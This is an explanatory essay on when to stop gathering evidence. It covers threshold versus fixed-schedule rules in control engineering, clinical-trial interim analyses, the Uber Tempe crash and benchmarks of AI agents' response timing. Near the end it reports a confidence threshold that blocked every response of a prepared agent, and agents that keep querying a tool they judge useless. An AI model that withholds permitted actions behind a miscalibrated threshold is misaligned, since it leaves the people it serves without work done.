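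Letting the quality of the evidence or the starting point vary between trials makes a constant-threshold model more realistic, but also lets it reproduce more of what a falling threshold predicts. Bhui kept the models simple for this reason and accepts that this limits the conclusions. The fall may also be too small to detect. Malhotra and colleagues estimated the best possible threshold for nine experiments like those in the two large comparisons and found it nearly flat in all of them, because few of the trials were close to impossible. They had to guess how much evidence participants got from each stimulus, but if their estimates are about right, a person who behaved perfectly in those experiments would have looked like someone with a constant threshold. The large comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether people lower their thresholds when doing so is beneficial.

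### Time without progress is evidence

An agent that doesn't know how good its evidence is should track both the probability that its current best answer is right and the probability that its source can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A long stretch without progress may lower the second probability without changing the first. The technician searching the server logs was in this position once there was a chance that someone had wiped them, and so is a program whose search tool keeps returning nothing useful.

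A long stretch without progress is evidence that the source is poor only if a good source would probably have produced something by then. If an alarm's sensor is known to be sound, a tie after 50 readings is bad luck and no reason to lower the threshold. If the agent knows only that the source is either good or slow, it may need to collect more evidence even though it should settle for less confidence, as the adviser's example with 95% and 60% assets shows.

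When the source turns out to be useless, the agent should go back to what it believed before it started looking. Malhotra and colleagues considered a case where 70% of assets are rising and half give only random signals. If the observations stay nearly balanced for a long time, the adviser should recommend buying, even if they lean slightly toward selling. For the fire alarm, if only one suspicious moment in a hundred is a real fire, a long near-tie means there is almost certainly no fire. But missing a fire is worse than a false alarm, so it may still be right to send someone to look.

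The agent may also be able to drop the question. If all assets are equally hard, an adviser who can skip one never should, because the next will take just as long. If half are random, the adviser should skip those that stay tied for a long time, provided that moving on is quick enough. In Malhotra and colleagues' example, skipping was worthwhile if moving on took as long as 20 observations, but if it took as long as 40, guessing and moving on was better.

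## When is a fixed schedule the better rule?

Control engineers have found an even larger gain from thresholds than statisticians have, but they still run many flight and train controls on fixed schedules. Their reasons also apply to decisions that don't involve machines.

### Correcting a drifting boat

Suppose wind and waves push a boat randomly east or west of the spot where it should stay. The average squared distance from the spot grows by one square metre a minute, and the crew can return the boat at any moment. They could do this every nine minutes, or whenever the boat is three metres off.

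Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) solved the general version of this problem in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*. On a fixed schedule, the average squared distance t minutes after a correction is t square metres. Its average over an interval of h minutes is h/2, or 4.5 square metres for a nine-minute interval.

With a threshold of d metres, the squared distance still grows by one square metre a minute on average, and it always equals d² when the crew steps in. The average interval is therefore d² minutes, which for a three-metre limit is nine minutes, the same as on the fixed schedule. A graph of how often the boat is at each position is a triangle that peaks at the spot and falls to zero d metres away on either side, which makes the average squared distance d²/6. This equals h/6, where h is the average interval, or 1.5 square metres for the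 three-metre limit.

For the same number of corrections, a fixed schedule leaves three times as much variance in the boat's position as the threshold does. To match the threshold, the crew would have to correct every three minutes. After nine minutes, the boat is within one metre of its spot 26% of the time, so correcting it achieves little. In another 10% of cases it is more than five metres away, and the correction comes too late.

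Both crews move the boat back instantly. An ordinary digital controller instead measures the error and applies a constant push until the next measurement, which leaves 4.7 times the variance of the threshold rule. Åström and Bernhardsson conclude that most of this gap comes from the timing, since a fixed schedule with instant corrections still leaves three times the variance. The threshold rule's advantage grows when errors tend to increase by themselves and corrections are far apart. Meng and Chen (2012), in *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control*, found that thresholds also do better in a class of systems with two linked quantities instead of one.

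These comparisons include the corrections but not the effort of watching the boat. In practice a computer would check the position at short, regular intervals, which adds almost no error if the checks are much more frequent than the corrections. If checking takes as much effort as correcting, the crew might as well correct at every check, and the threshold has no advantage.

### Why safety engineers use clocks

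In the 1990s, the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz argued for fixed schedules in computers that control machines. His paper *Should Responsive Systems be Event-Triggered or Time-Triggered?* (1993) compared event-triggered systems, which act when something happens, with time-triggered systems, which act when their clock reaches a set time.

*TTP* (Kopetz and Grünsteidl, 1994), which describes a system for exchanging messages between the computers in a car, illustrates the difference with elevators in a high-rise building. An event-triggered controller works out what to do each time someone presses a call button. A time-triggered controller scans all the buttons once a second and makes one new plan. If someone presses a button every few seconds, the event-triggered controller responds sooner. If people press many buttons every second, the event-triggered controller spends much of its time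 handling interruptions, while the time-triggered controller has the same amount of scheduling to do, so no number of button presses can overload it.

An engineer can therefore test a time-triggered system under its heaviest load before anyone uses it. A threshold rule is faster on average, but its response time varies, and for a car's brakes the slowest response matters more than the average.

A fixed schedule also makes failures easier to detect. In Kopetz and Grünsteidl's design, each computer sends its message at a set time, so the others detect a missing message as soon as that time has passed. If a sensor reports only when something changes, silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the sensor has failed.

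The content of the messages matters too. Kopetz and Bauer's *The Time-Triggered Architecture* distinguishes between reporting a state, such as "the valve is half open", and reporting a change, such as "the valve has opened a little further". A computer that misses a state report is right again after the next one, but a computer that misses a change report will have the wrong position until something corrects it.

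A fixed schedule can be the better rule when several parties must coordinate. Safety-critical machines often have several computers doing the same job, so that one can fail without harm. This works only if they all reach the same state at about the same time. But no two clocks agree perfectly, so two computers may record the same event one tick apart and disagree about whether it came before another event. Kopetz and Bauer's system divides time into short periods of activity separated by silence, and treats everything in the same period as simultaneous. All the computers then agree on the order without exchanging more messages. Committees set voting dates for a similar reason: if members voted whenever they felt sure, nobody would know when to count the votes.

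These ideas had reached industry by 2003. Kopetz and Bauer describe a 1997 demonstration car with electronically controlled brakes, and report that Alcatel chose the design for train control and Honeywell chose it for flight control.

Fixed schedules have drawbacks even in safety-critical work. Kopetz and Grünsteidl accept that time-triggered systems need more planning and are less flexible. In *Defending Event-Triggered Systems against Out-of-Envelope Environments*, Völp, Alkoudsi and colleagues add that such systems resist a flood of events only because they miss whatever happens between samples. If a valve opens and closes within one interval, the computer has no record that it moved. Bubbles in a nuclear reactor's cooling water can make a pressure sensor switch rapidly between high and low, and a computer that samples too slowly could miss the rapid switching. Völp and colleagues link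 this warning sign to the Three Mile Island accident.

Völp and colleagues propose that a computer should respond to events immediately, but only up to a set number in any time window, to limit its load. If a sensor exceeds that number, the computer suppresses the extra signals and raises an alarm that the sensor may be faulty.

Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, apply a similar limit to the boat problem by requiring a minimum gap after each correction. Without that gap, a threshold rule's worst-case load is unlimited, so engineers can't reserve room for it on a shared network. With a nine-minute gap and the best threshold, the boat's average squared distance is about 20% lower than with a nine-minute clock, and the crew corrects only about every 14.5 minutes. A clock that corrected every 14.5 minutes would leave twice the average squared distance of this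 threshold rule. With a higher threshold, the crew can match the accuracy of the nine-minute clock while correcting only every 25 minutes. The threshold rule therefore keeps most of its advantage over a clock even with the minimum gap.

### When nobody has checked the confidence

An overconfident agent stops too soon under a threshold rule, while a fixed schedule makes it collect the same amount of evidence however confident it is. Whether this improves the decision depends on how overconfident the agent is.

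When the fire alarm's sensor was right 60% of the time instead of 80%, a threshold of two readings gave the right answer 69% of the time, and a majority of five would give it 68% of the time. But suppose the alarm's designer believes that each reading is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. One reading then seems to be enough for 94% confidence, so the alarm acts after one reading and is right 80% of the time. A majority of five would be right 94% of the time.

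The length of the schedule also depends on someone's estimate of how good the sensor is, but it can be set in advance from past results, and the agent's mood or misjudgment on the day can't shorten it. Requiring a minimum number of readings gives some of the same protection. If the overconfident alarm has to take at least three readings before it applies its threshold, it is right 90% of the time.

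Henningsson and Cervin point out a similar weakness in control. The best threshold depends on how strong the disturbances are, while the setting of a clock does not. If the wind makes the boat's squared distance grow four times as fast, a crew that keeps its three-metre limit has to correct every 2.25 minutes on average instead of every nine. A crew on a nine-minute clock makes no more corrections than before, but its average squared distance rises from 4.5 to 18 square metres. The clock is the better rule for a crew that can't take on more work, but the threshold is better if the crew must keep the boat off the rocks.

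### Looking until the answer suits

A fixed schedule also protects against an agent that prefers a particular answer. Researchers testing a new drug traditionally decide in advance how many patients to study. At the end they calculate a z-score, the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the typical difference due to chance. They call the result significant if the score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the drug does nothing, they get a significant result 5% of the time, which is a false positive.

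The 5% false-positive rate holds only if the researchers look once. If they check the score as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, they have more chances of a false positive. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, gives the false-positive rate for equally spaced looks as 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones. A researcher who kept collecting data and checking indefinitely would be certain to find a significant result eventually, even if the drug did nothing.

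Companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a web page by showing each to some visitors. In simulations of such tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports false-positive rates above 8% with two looks at the data and 11% with four.

Wald's test also checks the data after every observation, but it applies its threshold to the likelihood ratio, and its error rates still hold. At a z-score of 1.96, the data are only 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% no matter when the test stops, the ratio has to reach 20, which takes a z-score of at least 2.45. A threshold of 1.96 is therefore too low for someone who checks repeatedly.

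Early stopping also distorts the estimate of how well a drug works. One of Lakens's designs first checks the results after 96 people and stops if the observed effect is at least 0.45 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.3, every trial that stops there overstates it by at least half. A fixed sample doesn't have this bias, which matters when doctors need to know the size of a benefit as well as whether it exists.

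### Scheduled looks with a higher bar

Trials on a fixed schedule have a serious drawback. If a drug is clearly saving lives halfway through, the patients in the untreated group shouldn't have to wait until the planned end to get it. Statisticians therefore let researchers check the results several times, in what are called interim analyses, but require stronger evidence at each one.

The table shows the z-scores that keep the overall false-positive rate at about 5% with five equally spaced looks at the data. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming figures come from DeMets and Lan (1994), *Interim Analysis*. The Peto column follows Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*.

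| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but its threshold at the last look is well above the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's method makes early stopping hard and keeps the threshold at the last look close to 1.96. It uses a constant threshold on the running total of the evidence, as Wald's test does, but with scheduled looks and a cap. The threshold on the z-score falls over time because the z-score at each look is the running total divided by the square root of the number of looks so far. Multiplying each entry in the column by that square root gives 4.56 every time.

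Lakens calculates how this affects the size of a trial designed to detect an effect of half a standard deviation 90% of the time. With a single look, the trial needs 172 people. A two-look design in Pocock's style needs up to 190. If the effect is real, 60% of such trials stop at the first look and the average size is about 132, but if there is no effect, the average is 186. A two-look design in the style of O'Brien and Fleming needs no more than 172 people and averages 149 if the effect is real, so the second look adds almost nothing to the maximum size.

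The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which DeMets and Lan describe, tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 patients using O'Brien and Fleming's method. An independent board planned to look at the deaths seven times. The z-score was close to the stopping threshold at the fifth look, and at the sixth it was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. The board didn't stop the trial automatically. The drug clearly worked for three years, but stopping would leave open whether patients should take it for five. After a long discussion, the board decided the results had to become public, and the trial ended almost a year early.

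The first scheduled look at the data can be enough to stop a trial. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brains of stroke patients. It was due to study 690 people, but the researchers stopped it after the first 174 had completed their 90-day follow-up. If the procedure had no effect, the probability of a result at least this strong would have been 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125 for that look. Adding the patients who had already joined by then barely changed the estimated benefit.

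Researchers can also stop a trial because it is unlikely to succeed, which is called stopping for futility. A trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, also described in Ciolino and colleagues' guide, ended after 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients because the treatment was making no difference. Stopping only for futility doesn't raise the false-positive rate, since it never leads researchers to declare that a treatment works, but it can make them miss a real effect.

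### Spending an allowance for error

The calculations for the heart attack trial assumed that each look at the data would add the same amount of new information, but the board met on set dates, and deaths don't occur at a steady rate. It was also unclear what threshold the board should have used if it had wanted an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a function that determines how much of the budget they may have used by the time they have a given fraction of the data. At each look, they calculate the bar that uses up the amount now due. One such function, which resembles Pocock's method, is

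error allowed so far = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

where t is the fraction of the data collected and e is about 2.718. Halfway through, it has allowed 3.1 of the 5 percentage points. Lakens's version of the O'Brien-Fleming method has allowed only 0.3 points by then.

Researchers no longer have to fix the number or dates of their looks at the data in advance. In one of Lakens's examples, researchers planned their first look after 66 people but took it only after 76. They raised the significance level for that look from 2.26% to 2.53%, lowered it slightly for the next, and continued the study.

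However, the dates of the looks must not depend on the results, as they would if someone looked again as soon as the score came close to the bar. DeMets and Lan report that doing this has little effect on the false-positive rate with the usual functions, even if the researchers more than double the frequency of their looks. But someone set on cheating who could also choose an unusual function could double that rate.

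Regulators still prefer fixed plans. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, recommends that companies specify the number and timing of interim analyses before a trial starts, and that they use methods that allow the trial to depart from its planned rule if, for example, a safety problem appears. The plan protects against bias from researchers who want a drug to succeed, while an independent board can still respond to unexpected events.

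### Tests with no last look

A company can run a test on its website for as long as it likes, and managers can check the results every hour. It is then unrealistic to plan the number of looks in advance, so statisticians have developed anytime-valid tests, which control the error rate no matter when the researcher stops.

The simplest version uses the argument behind Wald's bounds. If there is no effect, a researcher who stops only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 will report one at most 5% of the time. If the size of the effect is unknown, the researcher can average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible sizes, chosen in advance, and the same argument holds.

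An anytime-valid test lets researchers look at the data whenever they like, but it needs a higher threshold than a fixed schedule. If the range of effect sizes it covers is a bell curve centred on zero, the z-score must reach at least 3.0, and more at most sample sizes. The threshold is 1.96 for a single look and 2.41 for each of five looks under Pocock's design. Researchers who can commit to a few looks should do so, because they will need less data to detect the same effect. An anytime-valid test makes sense if nobody can control when people look or act on what they see.

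*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) requires a result to be significant at several looks instead of one, which allows a less strict significance level at each look. Suppose a website plans ten looks and accepts a 5% false-positive rate. If one significant look is enough, it can use a level of 0.5% at each look. If two are required, it can use 1%, because ten looks then produce 0.1 false alarms on average, so two or more can occur in at most 5% of tests. The paper also extends the method to tests with no set end.

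A test with no cap may still go on for too long. Wald's test never became common in clinical trials, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because it can continue indefinitely if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. A trial needs a budget and a date by which patients will learn the result. The cap in the O'Brien-Fleming method provides both, with a small loss of efficiency.

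### Timers and notifications for software agents

In practice, researchers running trials use a schedule to decide when to look, a threshold to decide whether to act, and a cap to decide when to give up. Machines can combine clocks and thresholds in other ways. In *Holistic Scheduling and Analysis of Mixed Time/Event-Triggered Distributed Embedded Systems*, Pop, Eles and Peng cite a comparison from the car industry which concluded that neither running tasks by the clock nor running them in response to events is always best, and that one system can use the clock for some tasks and events for others.

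A software agent waiting for something faces the same choice, since it can wake on a timer or when another program notifies it. Suppose a coding agent has started a test that takes an hour on average. Each check on the test costs 10 cents of computing, and each minute between the end of the test and the agent's next step costs 3 cents. If the agent checks every 20 minutes, on average it makes 3.5 checks and notices the result 10 minutes late, for a total of 65 cents, the lowest of any fixed interval. Checking every 5 minutes would cost about $1.33. If the test program sends a notification when it finishes, the agent wakes once, without delay, for 10 cents.

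But if the test program crashes before sending the notification, an agent that relies on it waits forever and looks the same as an agent whose test is still running. A backup timer that makes the agent check every two hours limits how long a crash can go unnoticed, and it rarely fires when everything works.

An agent that wakes for every message in a busy inbox can wake too often. Reading the messages in batches every ten minutes limits how often it wakes, and a separate rule can let urgent messages through immediately. That rule needs its own limit, or a faulty sender that marks everything as urgent will keep waking the agent.

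## What happens when a machine works to a fixed time limit?

A badly set timer in a coding agent wastes a few cents, but a fixed delay in a moving car can contribute to a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

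### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was traveling in the right lane at 44 mph, on a dry road with street lights. The woman was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane, and treated anything of type "other" as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever an object's type changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

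| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 0.2 g |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 0.2 g |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 0.3 g |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 0.3 g |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 0.3 to 0.4 g |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 0.4 g |
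| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 0.4 g |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 0.7 g |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | 0.9 g |

Radar made the first detection, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, made the later ones. The values in the last column are calculated from the NTSB's speeds and distances, assuming that the brakes act immediately. One g is the acceleration of gravity, and police tests found that the SUV could brake at about 0.92 g on that road.

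At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

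### Evidence that the software discarded

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but it could have predicted from her positions alone that she would enter the SUV's lane. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later, when she entered the left lane, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and enter the SUV's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, almost exactly when the software first placed her partly inside it. The software therefore had enough data to predict the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, when ordinary firm braking would still have stopped the SUV.

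A confidence threshold only works if evidence accumulates. In Tempe, each new position of the woman should have added to a running total of evidence that she would enter the SUV's lane, however the system had labeled her at the time. If the total keeps returning to zero, it can cross the threshold only when a single observation is strong enough. There, that happened when she was already in the SUV's path.

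### A one-second delay to avoid false alarms

Uber added the delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and it didn't want the car to brake violently for them, which is dangerous on a public road. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these.

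The delay lasted one second no matter how much time was left. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the braking it allowed, which built up gradually to at most 0.71 g, could not prevent a collision. If the hazard stayed where it was, the delay therefore began only when that braking was already too weak, and waiting made the problem worse. Waiting could help only if the alarm was false, the hazard moved, a way around it opened up or the operator stepped in.

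At 44 mph, with those limits on braking, the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. It could have used any time before that to check for a false alarm. With 3.9 seconds left it had 1.8 seconds to spare, and with 1.2 seconds left it had none. A rule that compared the time remaining with the time needed to stop would have allowed the check in the first case and skipped it in the second.

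If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, then under the cost-ratio rule the software should brake once the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. A noisy detector would cross such a low threshold constantly, so the software needs to gather evidence early and use milder responses first. An unnecessary alert does little harm, so the software can sound one at even lower confidence than it needs for braking.

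Removing the delay alone would not have prevented this crash, because most of the opportunity to avoid it had passed before the delay began. The allowed braking took up to 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 32 and 35 mph. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

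### An operator with almost no warning

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she was looking down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the SUV's full 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, although a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at its original speed in the same time.

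An operator who waited for the software's alert could not have reacted in time. Earlier in the same trip, the operator took control three seconds after the software signaled that it was switching itself off. An alert at the start of the delay would have left her 1.2 seconds. She was therefore a useful backup only if she watched the road without relying on the software, and people who supervise a reliable machine for long periods tend to stop watching closely. About five months before the trip, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

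### The official cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

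The NTSB did not include the delay in the crash's probable cause. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be technically reasonable in experimental software. It objected that Uber combined the delay with a design that would not brake if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, suggested that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and that the car would have missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

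Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with several changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its type changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even when this would only reduce the force of a crash. Braking could also build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.
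- Each car carried two operators, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the software would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation included all the software changes at once, so it can't show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

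### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, also sets a fixed time of ten seconds for handing control to a driver, according to Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*. At its speed, the Tempe car would have covered about 650 feet in ten seconds, but its radar first detected the woman from about 350 feet away.

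A ten-second limit therefore suits events that the car can predict, such as the end of the road section where the system works. Uber's software similarly gave the operator an early alert before the car left its mapped area, but only a last-moment one if a sensor failed. The car has to deal with any sudden hazard itself, including one that appears during the ten seconds. The limit is also the same for a driver who is watching the road and one who is reading, although the one who is reading needs longer.

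Extra seconds don't help if nobody is in the driver's seat. In June 2026 a UN agency adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, and keep monitoring and recording data from the vehicles.

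### A conveyor where lateness suddenly costs everything

Experiments can measure the harm from late decisions separately from the harm from bad ones. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a conveyor belt that carries each part to a sorting gate 400 milliseconds after a camera detects it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes, even if it is defective. They compared a small trained model with a script that always had access to the part's true state, and added a fixed delay after every answer.

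With delays of up to 380 milliseconds, the script's errors cost 0.03 units per part, the same as with no delay. Even with no delay, the trained model's errors cost 0.84 units more per part than the script's, because it let 11.2% of the defective parts through. With delays of 400 milliseconds or more, both made every decision too late, so every part passed and each cost 7.52 units per part, which a better model would not have reduced.

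There is no penalty for waiting on this conveyor until the time limit, so an agent that can gather more evidence should use nearly all the time available, which is close to following a fixed schedule. A confidence threshold would still work, but stopping early has no benefit unless the agent has other parts to inspect.

The agent does need to know how much its own response time varies. When Shin and colleagues varied the script's delay by up to 50 milliseconds either side of a 360-millisecond average, the script was late for 30.4% of parts, and the cost per part rose from 0.03 to 2.06. Each late part cost nearly 7 units on average. If waiting slightly longer makes one more part in a hundred late, the cost per part rises by about 0.07, more than twice the original 0.03.

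The trained model normally answered in 3.7 milliseconds, but when four simulations ran at once on the same computer, one answer in a hundred took more than 67 milliseconds. Under that load, with delays of 340 to 370 milliseconds, the model was late for 6% to 13% of parts, compared with less than half a percent when the simulations ran one at a time. The agent should therefore base its safety margin on its slowest answers under a realistic load rather than its typical ones.

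Ordinary tests can hide such losses. In the same study, a similar model played a shooting game that advances in steps of 28.6 milliseconds. The model hit 98.6% of its shots when the test rounded its response time to whole steps, but only 83.8% when the game ran on a real clock. Part of the loss came from the computer. On a second machine with steadier timing, waiting for the model's answers no longer lowered accuracy, although the model still made worse decisions than the script it had learned from.

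### When a fast model beats more accurate ones

Many programs keep applying their last decision until a new one arrives. An answer doesn't become useless at any single moment, but while it is late, the program acts on an outdated decision. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests language models in this situation. One example is a call centre that must pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details.

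The benchmark has eight scripted scenarios from software debugging, an assembly station, customer support calls and voice-controlled presentations. Each scenario has 60 updates, and written rules determine the right decision after each one. Lin and Wang measured how much of the time the current decision was correct at update intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds. Their main score is an average over that range that gives each doubling of the interval equal weight.

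| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy if time is ignored | Share of time correct, main score | Share of time correct, 8 seconds between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% | 76.7% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% | 61.6% |

Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, had the best main score of the three although it was wrong more than a third of the time. Astra almost never made a wrong judgment, but its answers were out of date 47% of the time.

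The order reverses when updates are slower because Astra's delay then takes up a smaller share of the time. Astra takes 2.35 seconds to decide, so each time the right decision changes, it leaves the wrong one in place for about that long. The right decision changes every 2.6 updates on average, or about every 21 seconds when updates are 8 seconds apart. Astra should then be correct about 89% of the time, close to the 87.5% that Lin and Wang measured. By the same calculation, Astra overtakes Jev once the right decision lasts about six seconds on average.

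Jev's lead therefore depends on the range of speeds and the weighting. If the score leaves out intervals shorter than one second, Astra and Terra both score higher than Jev. Jev also did worse than both on software debugging, where it was right only 41% of the time even when time was ignored.

A threshold rule for this kind of task has to compare a new answer with the current decision. The right decision changes after 37.5% of updates, so a decision that was certainly right one update ago has about a 62% chance of still being right. A new answer should replace it only if the new answer's chance of being correct is higher. Jev's average accuracy is almost exactly 62%, so replacing a decision that was right one update ago with Jev's answer helps only if Jev's confidence shows which of its answers are better than average.

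Lin and Wang calculated what would happen if a fast model answered first and a slower one corrected it. Their best pair, a fast model from Perplexity corrected by Astra, was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone. When Terra corrected a fast model that was right only 22% of the time, the pair was right 43.8% of the time, worse than Terra's 55.5% alone, because the bad first answers kept replacing good decisions. These figures come from combining separate recordings, so they don't include any slowdown from running two models at once.

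The pair also needs a rule for answers that arrive out of order. With updates every second, one pair's score fell from 56.7% to 49.4% when slow answers to older updates could replace fast answers to newer ones.

### Time limits already built into everyday systems

Dong and colleagues surveyed 19 documented response windows, the periods in which a person or program can respond to something or see it on screen. They range from about a tenth of a second to two minutes:

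- **Less than a second:** blocking an attack in a fighting game (83–167 milliseconds), a double tap on an Android phone (300 milliseconds) and a double click in Windows (500 milliseconds by default).
- **One to ten seconds:** brief messages on an Android phone (2 or 3.5 seconds), Windows notifications (5 seconds) and the walk signal at a US pedestrian crossing (4–7 seconds).
- **Ten seconds or more:** the driver takeover request (10 seconds), one-time login codes (30 seconds) and approving a login with Duo, a security app (60 seconds).

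The agents in their experiments read the screen and press keys, and they typically took 567 to 730 milliseconds to respond. That is too slow for most of the windows in the first group but leaves time to look again in the last group. An agent's threshold therefore has to account for both the length of the window and how long one more look takes.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether an agent could prepare its responses before the event. The agent had to press whichever of three keys a brief message specified. An agent that worked out its answer after seeing the message succeeded in 21 of 42 trials when the message lasted 650 milliseconds, and in none when it lasted 500. An agent that had already prepared a response for each key succeeded in 33 trials at 650 milliseconds and 28 at 500. Preparation took about two seconds, and this agent failed every time it had one second or less of warning.

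Preparation works only if the agent can list the possible responses in advance. On 39 tasks from another benchmark, prepared responses succeeded on 6 and the ordinary agent on 7. The ordinary agent did better on tasks that had several steps or where information appeared late.

In one of these experiments, a confidence threshold blocked every response. The message could ask for any of five keys, and Dong and colleagues told the agent that the keys' probabilities were 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The agent prepared responses for the four most likely keys and recorded each key's probability as its confidence in that response. The program pressed a key only if the agent's confidence was at least 45%, so the agent that prepared responses succeeded in none of 42 trials, while the ordinary agent succeeded in 39. Without the threshold, the prepared agent would have pressed the right key in 40.

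The 35% was the chance, before the message appeared, that the most likely key would be the one requested. Once the agent has read the message, what matters is the chance that it read it correctly, which is close to 100%. The program compared its threshold with the 35%, which left out the most important evidence, the message itself.

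## Do AI agents stop when the evidence is sufficient?

A conveyor belt imposes a time limit, but a software agent that searches for information or reasons through a problem usually has to decide for itself when it has enough evidence, and it can stop too late or too soon.

### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents give up on a tool that has failed. Seven language-model agents answered questions that each depended on two facts. Every question came with ten encyclopedia paragraphs, two of which held those facts. An agent could take up to eight actions per question, each time searching the paragraphs, looking up a keyword or giving its final answer. An unanswered question counted as wrong.

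The team made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, broke down from the third result on, or worked the whole time. An agent would do badly if it always gave up at the first bad result or if it never gave up.

After each result, the team copied the conversation and asked the agent, on the copy, whether the result was useful. They then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. Every agent whose verdicts the team recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. When a paragraph with a needed fact first appeared, most of these agents also correctly called it useful 77–98% of the time, though the weakest did so only 57% of the time.

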